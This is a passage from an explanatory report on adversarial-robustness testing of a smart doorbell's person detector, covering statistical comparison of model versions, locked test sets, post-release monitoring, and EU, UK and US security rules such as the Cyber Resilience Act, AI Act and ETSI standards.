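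The outside tester should receive a finished doorbell, the threat models and a clear goal, such as opening the lock or reaching the door without an alert. Five days is a reasonable start for a small product. If the budget allows, the tester should have the source code and the list of defences for the last two days, to avoid spending all the time working out how the doorbell works. The maker also needs to leave time before launch to fix what the tester finds.

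### Comparing two versions when results are noisy

Suppose the current detector gets 600 of 1,000 pictures right under attack and a new one gets 580. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the 2-point drop looks like noise. The team can learn more by comparing the two detectors' answers on each picture.

Let b be the number of pictures that only the current version gets right, and c the number that only the new version gets right. As a rule of thumb, the difference is probably real if

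|b − c| > 2√(b + c)

If b is 45 and c is 25, the difference is 20 and the limit is 16.7, so the new version is probably worse. If b is 160 and c is 140, the difference is still 20 but the limit is 34.6, so chance could easily explain it. This rule assumes the pictures are independent. If many come from the same homes, the team should compare the versions home by home.

When a team compares two versions of a model, both must face attacks of equal strength. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting clean and robust accuracy under equal budgets, including the number of steps, random starts and queries. The team also has to attack each version separately, because adversarial images saved from an older version can reveal that an old problem has returned but can't show that a new model is more robust.

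Training adds further noise, because it starts from random numbers. If five training runs of the same design give robust accuracies between 57% and 61%, a score of 60% from a single run of a new design does not show an improvement. Small models train quickly enough for the team to train each design five times and compare the averages. The team should then test the exact copy it intends to ship.

### When developers learn the test

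A fixed test set becomes less informative each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they test 50 detectors, each with a true robust accuracy of 60%, on 1,000 pictures. If the errors were independent, the best score would be about 3.5 points too high by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows as the team tries more versions.

The team therefore needs two test sets. Developers can use the first every day and examine each failure. Someone outside the development team keeps the second locked, runs it only on release candidates, and tells the developers whether each candidate passed each gate without showing them the pictures. These results still reveal a little about the locked set, so the maker should regularly replace part of it with pictures from new homes.

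Some attacks also need to be kept out of the nightly run. If it always uses PGD with the same settings, developers will tend to keep changes that defeat PGD, including changes that only mask gradients. The keeper of the locked set can hold back one kind of attack and one set of physical disguises until release. For the doorbell, these might be a label-only attack and a large cardboard box. Once developers have worked on a failure caused by a disguise, that disguise moves to the daily set and the keeper chooses another.

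### Testing after release

An update should first go to a small group of customers. Booth and colleagues recommend releasing updates in stages, with time to wait for feedback. They also recommend providing a way to return to the last working version and preventing unauthorised returns to a vulnerable one. If an update breaks one doorbell in 500, a first group of 1,000 has an 86% chance of including at least one broken unit. The waiting time also matters, because a fault that slowly fills the memory may take ten days to appear.

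Not every update needs all the release tests. NIST's AI supplement says to retest a model after retraining or when new data sources are added, but other changes can also affect a doorbell's robustness:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model or new training data | New attacks on the model, the locked test set, and approaches in ordinary clothes and in disguise |
| Different alert threshold | Missed people, false alarms and energy use |
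| New compiler or quantisation tool | Comparison of board and computer, and saved adversarial pictures |
| New supplier for the image sensor | Physical approaches with the new units |
| Changed cloud service | Network and cloud failures, using every firmware version still in use |
| Changed radio or update code | Fuzzing and power cuts |

The maker also has to keep old hardware for these tests. If it sold three versions of the doorbell, it needs working units of all three, and the software that built their firmware, for as long as it supports them.

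Monitoring can detect widespread problems. The maker can count alerts, restarts, missed online reports and battery changes without collecting video. If 1,000 homes normally produce 5,000 person alerts a day and an update reduces that to 4,500, the drop will be obvious. But a single undetected burglar changes the total by one, which is too little to notice. The maker has to find such failures through owners' reports and through clips that the motion sensor saved even though the detector found nobody. It should examine those clips only with the owner's permission.

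Suppose an owner reports that the doorbell missed a courier carrying a large parcel. The team can turn the incident into a test as follows:

1. Reproduce the failure with the saved clip or a similar parcel.
2. Find the cause. The parcel may hide the courier's body, or the detector may label the whole shape as a box.
3. Write the smallest test that fails on the current version.
4. Try related cases, such as a suitcase, a pushchair and a sheet of cardboard.
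5. Fix the detector and check that ordinary visitors still trigger alerts.
6. Add the clip to the tests that run on each code change, and give different parcel clips to the keeper of the locked set.

Booth and colleagues recommend testing for previously reported flaws so that developers don't reintroduce them. They also advise searching for similar flaws, as in step 4, instead of waiting for someone to report them.

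Before any incident, the maker should decide what would justify withdrawing a model. NIST recommends criteria for stopping a model's use and for returning to an earlier version. The doorbell's maker might withdraw an update if confirmed misses in the first 1,000 homes are more than double the usual number. The usual number must be large enough for this comparison, since an increase from one to three could easily be chance.

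### What the published methods cover

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework groups its advice into preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software, and responding to flaws. It applies to software for IoT devices, and the draft of version 1.2 adds a practice on reliable updates. By design, it doesn't prescribe methods, so a maker still has to choose which attacks to test and which metrics and thresholds to use.

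The AI supplement adds adversarial testing, automated tests in the development process, and adversarial samples in training and test data to version 1.1 of the general framework, so a maker has to use the two documents together. NIST wrote the supplement for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as having at least tens of billions of parameters. A doorbell's detector may have one million, but the advice on testing still makes sense for a model that small. The supplement does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, when a doorbell is exposed to jammers, frost and failed updates.

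Zhang and colleagues' *SecMLOps* framework covers more of a model's life. It adds security work, from design to monitoring, to MLOps, the practice of automating how a team trains, releases and monitors models. The framework defines eight roles, from business stakeholder to a specialist who runs security tests and handles incidents. A company of four can't assign each role to a different person, but it can use the list to check that someone is responsible for each task. One person might look after both the data and the model, as long as someone else keeps the locked test set.

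None of this guidance proves that adding such tests makes products safer. The *SecMLOps* paper applies its framework to a pedestrian detector under several attacks and examines the trade-off between security and performance. A case study of one system can show whether particular defences work there, but not whether teams that follow the framework ship fewer flaws. For software in general, Menzies and colleagues cite a study that found fewer severe defects in large or complex systems whose developers followed a stricter process. This correlation may not be causal, because careful teams may differ from others in many ways. A stronger study would assign similar products to development with or without the tests, then count the flaws outsiders found after release.

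A maker can collect weaker but useful evidence from its own work by recording when each flaw arose, which test or person found it, and how long the repair took. If customers found 18 of 120 flaws in one year, for example, the team can review which existing test should have caught each of the 18 and what a new test would cost to run. The team should be more cautious about removing a test that has found nothing. If updates succeed through 50 power cuts, the update code may be sound, but the next change to it could break it.

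## What do laws and standards require, and what do developers do in practice?

Since September 2026, companies that sell connected devices in the European Union have had to report actively exploited flaws within a day. From December 2027, they will also have to test their devices' security regularly. Under the law, makers can choose most of the tests themselves, and a doorbell could meet the main standard for consumer devices even if no one had tested its detector against attacks.

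### The Cyber Resilience Act

Both duties come from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to hardware and software that connects to a device or network, and to any remote service that the maker designed and the product needs. For the doorbell, that includes the cloud functions that let an owner control it from a phone, but not a cloud service that another company designed independently.

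The maker must first assess the product's cybersecurity risks, considering how and where people will use it, what it has to protect and how long it will stay in use. The results must then guide every stage from planning to maintenance. A team that has written threat models and turned them into tests has already done much of this.

In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. Makers must not judge risks by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If no available measure deals with a risk adequately, the maker may have to change the product's design or purpose. For example, a doorbell that can't reliably reject forged unlock commands might have to ship without remote unlocking. The guidance isn't binding, but regulators will probably rely on it to interpret the rules consistently,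 according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

Annex I of the law lists the security requirements (reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*). The requirements describe results but do not prescribe tests, so the tests in the second column below are only examples.

| Requirement | A test for the doorbell |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale | Look up every component in databases of known flaws |
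| Protection from unauthorised access | Send an unlock command without logging in |
| Protection of data, commands and programs from manipulation | Try to install an altered update or model file |
| Essential functions stay available, even after an incident | Cut the network, the cloud service and the power |
| Security updates can fix vulnerabilities | Interrupt an update and check that the next attempt works |
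| A record of relevant activity | Open the lock and look for the entry |

The second part of the annex, on handling vulnerabilities, requires the maker to list at least the main software components in a machine-readable format, fix vulnerabilities without delay, distribute updates securely, and apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, repeating the same tests mechanically is not enough. The maker must regularly check whether new threats call for different tests, and test more often if the product carries more risk.

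Test reports go into the product's technical documentation, which the maker must keep for at least ten years and show to the authorities on request. The maker must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If the maker counts five years from each sale and sells the doorbell for three years, it will need working test equipment for eight years.

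### Old designs and retrained models

Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Orrick notes that older designs aren't exempt, so a doorbell that is a prototype today will have to comply if its maker puts new units on the market in 2028. The maker won't have to redesign it if the risk assessment shows that the existing protections are adequate. In the meantime, EU rules for radio equipment set cybersecurity requirements for Wi-Fi products. A Commission draft would repeal those rules on the day the CRA applies in full, according to the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation.

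Retraining a model makes it harder to decide when a product needs a new assessment. Under the CRA, a product counts as new after a "substantial modification". For software, the guidance bases this on whether an update changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risk or affects its compliance. An update that lets the doorbell open the lock for familiar faces would probably count, but a patch for a memory error normally would not.

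Retraining the person detector on new pictures is a less obvious case, because the purpose stays the same but the new version may miss people the old one detected. Makers don't have to repeat tests on parts that a modification doesn't affect, so the doorbell's maker could keep its fuzzing results for the radio code, but it would still need to test the new model against attacks.

### Who checks the doorbell?

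Most makers may assess their own products, but stricter procedures apply to products classed as "important" under the CRA. Class I includes smart door locks and security cameras. Class II, which has stricter requirements, includes intrusion detection systems.

Springlex's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) reproduces the Commission's technical descriptions. The description of smart-home security products covers those that protect people's physical security at home and can be managed remotely. It mentions home security cameras but not doorbells. A doorbell that warns of strangers and opens a lock very likely fits this description, while one that only shows who rang might not. Orrick writes that promotional materials help determine a product's core function, so a maker that advertises protection against burglars will find it hard to argue that its doorbell isn't a security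 product.

The maker of a Class I product can normally rely on its own assessment only if it applies a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Otherwise an outside body must examine the product. No such standard existed for the CRA on 11 November 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026). The European standards body ETSI had finished consulting on 17 drafts, which were awaiting a formal vote. The draft for locks, cameras and alarms is EN 304 632, according to *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home products with security functionalities*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

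The drafts differ greatly in their level of detail. The draft for boot managers, the programs that start a device, contains about 100 requirements, while the one for security monitoring software contains about two dozen, although both have to cover the same part of Annex I.

The general standards, which apply to all kinds of product, are also unfinished. Applus+ Laboratories, a testing company, expected the standard on principles of cyber resilience in November 2026, but the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025) gives February 2027. Another standard, on general security requirements, was still in development. If the Commission doesn't cite the camera standard well before December 2027, many makers may need outside assessors at the same time.

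### Reporting an attack within a day

The reporting duties, which began on 11 September 2026, also cover products already on the market by that date, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A maker must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

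The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the reporting deadlines. If the doorbell's maker confirms that burglars are opening locks with a malformed packet, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of confirming this and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix being ready. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The maker must also tell the affected owners.

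According to Jones Day, the 24-hour deadline runs from when the maker has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw. Breaking the CRA's rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, but the law exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

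The reporting duty suits an attack like the malformed packet, which may leave crash records on many doorbells. It is less useful against disguises, because if a burglar wears a printed pattern and the detector finds nobody, the maker will usually never learn of it. It is also unclear whether such a pattern exploits a "vulnerability" in the legal sense, because Annex I doesn't mention machine-learning models. The reporting period starts only when the maker knows about an attack, so a company that never examines missed detections will have less to report.

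### The AI Act and attacks on models

The EU's AI Act mentions attacks on models only in its rules for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, poisoning and adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, and systems must also be resilient to errors and faults. The legal text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate".

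Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no attack method, perturbation budget or pass mark. It requires makers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but doesn't expressly mention robust accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms with those that machine-learning researchers use, so that standards can specify how to measure robustness.

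If a product falls under both laws, Article 12 of the CRA lets a maker that meets the CRA's requirements count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. The maker's declaration of conformity must also show that the product reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Annex I of the CRA doesn't mention adversarial examples, but the AI Act's preamble says the risk assessment for such a product should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the two laws fit together.

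The doorbell is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act if it only detects that a person is present. An AI system can be high-risk if it has one of the uses the Act lists, such as identifying people remotely by their faces. It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under certain product-safety laws.

A person detector doesn't identify anyone, and a part that only sends alerts is hard to describe as a safety component. The CRA isn't one of the product-safety laws on the AI Act's list, so an outside check of the doorbell's cybersecurity would not by itself make it high-risk. A model that stops a factory press when it detects a hand is a much clearer case of a high-risk system. Recognising familiar faces could make the doorbell high-risk too, because it would compare visitors with stored faces without their active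 involvement. A maker that plans this feature should get legal advice before collecting training pictures.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties of makers of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### A device can pass with an untested model

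ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (EN 303 645) is the best-known standard for consumer devices and covers smart cameras, door locks and alarm systems. According to the testing company jtsec's list of provisions, the standard forbids passwords and keys written into the device's source code and requires best-practice cryptography, but only recommends using reviewed or evaluated cryptographic software.

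ETSI's companion document, TS 103 701, explains how to assess a device against the standard. The maker describes how the device meets each provision, and the assessor checks both the description and the device itself. These checks would catch the fixed passwords that researchers have found in smart cameras.

EN 303 645 also requires devices to validate data that arrives through user interfaces, other programs or networks, but not images from their own cameras. A doorbell with unique passwords, encrypted video and signed updates could therefore pass even if its detector missed everyone behind an umbrella.

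The newer drafts may leave a similar gap. ETSI's draft for voice assistants, *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), has requirements on checking external input, limiting incoming traffic, working without a network, and recovering after a power cut. Several of these match the fault tests for the doorbell. None of the titles of its technical requirements mentions prompt injection or any other attack on a model. An assessor could read "sanitisation of external data input" to include instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, but another might check only for malformed data.

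EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline standard for securing AI, deals with models directly. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to the end of its life. It addresses threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and requires developers to test the security of their models and systems before release. It doesn't specify which attacks to test or what attack budget to use, so two companies could both follow it and run tests of very different strength.

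The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to certify a network. Such certification is more practical for a small sensor model than for a large detector. The series helps a team choose a method, but the team must still decide how much robustness the product needs.

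A maker that wants evidence about its model therefore has to combine these documents. It could use EN 303 645 for the device, EN 304 223 for how the team builds and maintains the model, and ISO/IEC 24029 for choosing the robustness test. It would also have to supply its own threat model, budget and pass mark.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since April 2024, but it is much narrower than the CRA. It bans universal default passwords and requires makers to explain how to report security problems and state how long they will provide security updates. None of these duties requires testing the model. The UK government also published a voluntary code of practice for AI security in January 2025, which became the basis for EN 304 223.

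The United States has no general federal law of this kind for consumer devices. A 2020 law sets security requirements for connected devices that federal agencies buy or use, and the Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary security label for consumer products in 2024. NIST's development frameworks are also voluntary for most companies. A maker that sells the same doorbell in all three markets will probably design it to meet the CRA, since the other rules are less strict.

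### What developers have told researchers

In 2020, most companies that used machine learning were poorly prepared for attacks on it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, from small businesses to large corporations and government bodies. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance.

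That is 89%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval would run from about 72% to 98% even if the organisations had been chosen at random. The figure also measures a lack of tools, so it doesn't show how many organisations ran tests. A team without special tools might still have tried a few attacks by hand, and one with good tools might never have used them.

Free tools have improved a great deal since then. AutoAttack came out in the same year as the interviews, so a shortage of software is now a weaker excuse, at least for image classifiers. Other obstacles are harder to remove. Mink and colleagues (2023), in *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies don't defend their models. The interviews revealed three main barriers:

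- Employers gave staff little reason to work on such attacks and few ways to learn about them.
- Staff couldn't judge how much risk their own model faced, so they couldn't decide what to do about it.
- The company's structure and goals favoured other work.

A free attack library doesn't solve any of these problems. A manager who sees no risk won't give the team a week to use it, and the team can't show that the risk exists without a test. One day of attacks on the first prototype is short enough to fit in and can produce a concrete failure to show the manager.

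The number of defences an organisation uses also seems to depend on whether it has been exposed to threats or expects to become a target. Grosse and colleagues (2023) found this in a survey of 139 practitioners, reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. The finding fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that companies should prepare first for likely attacks. But past experience is a poor guide for a new product, because a prototype has no history of attacks.

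These three studies are better evidence of developers' reasons than of how common testing is. None focused on makers of connected devices, and people who agree to discuss the security of machine learning may be more interested in it than their colleagues. All three came out before the CRA became law, so they can't show whether it has changed anyone's behaviour.

### More testing or more paperwork?

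Legal duties could remove some of the barriers that Mink's interviewees described. A possible fine of €15 million gives managers a reason to assign staff to testing, and someone has to decide which threats matter for the risk assessment. Makers also can't leave the work until the end, because the results have to influence the design. For Class I products without a harmonised standard, an outside body examines the evidence and carries out or commissions tests.

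The same rules could also produce documents that reveal little about security. *Article 15*, a guide to the AI Act from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check of whether the maker has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust, and a report of that test would get the same "yes" as a report of a thorough one.

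Small companies also have less time for both testing and documentation. If a team of three spends six weeks documenting its passwords and update process, it may drop the two days it had planned for testing attacks on the model. The Commission has tried to limit this burden through guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the guidance in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) because it makes routine security fixes less likely to cause disproportionate compliance work.

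The rules will probably make tests that match clear requirements more common, such as checks of passwords, components and updates. An authority can ask for the component list and check it for known flaws. The rules are less likely to have this effect on tests that attack the model, except in high-risk systems, because an authority has no agreed attack or pass mark to check against. The final camera standard could change that for doorbells if it included even one test with a set attack and pass mark.

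Incident reports may eventually provide better evidence about what attackers do. The CRA requires ENISA to analyse the reports every two years, with the first analysis due by September 2028. If the analysis describes attackers fooling models in products on sale, makers will find it harder to treat such attacks as a laboratory problem. The absence of such cases will be only weak evidence that the attacks don't happen, because undetected attacks go unreported.

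Until then, the maker's own risk assessment may influence model testing more than any standard does. If that assessment includes a burglar who hides from the detector, the maker has to explain how the doorbell deals with that risk, and an assessor can ask for the test results. If it doesn't, nothing in Annex I will specifically prompt the assessor to ask about the detector.
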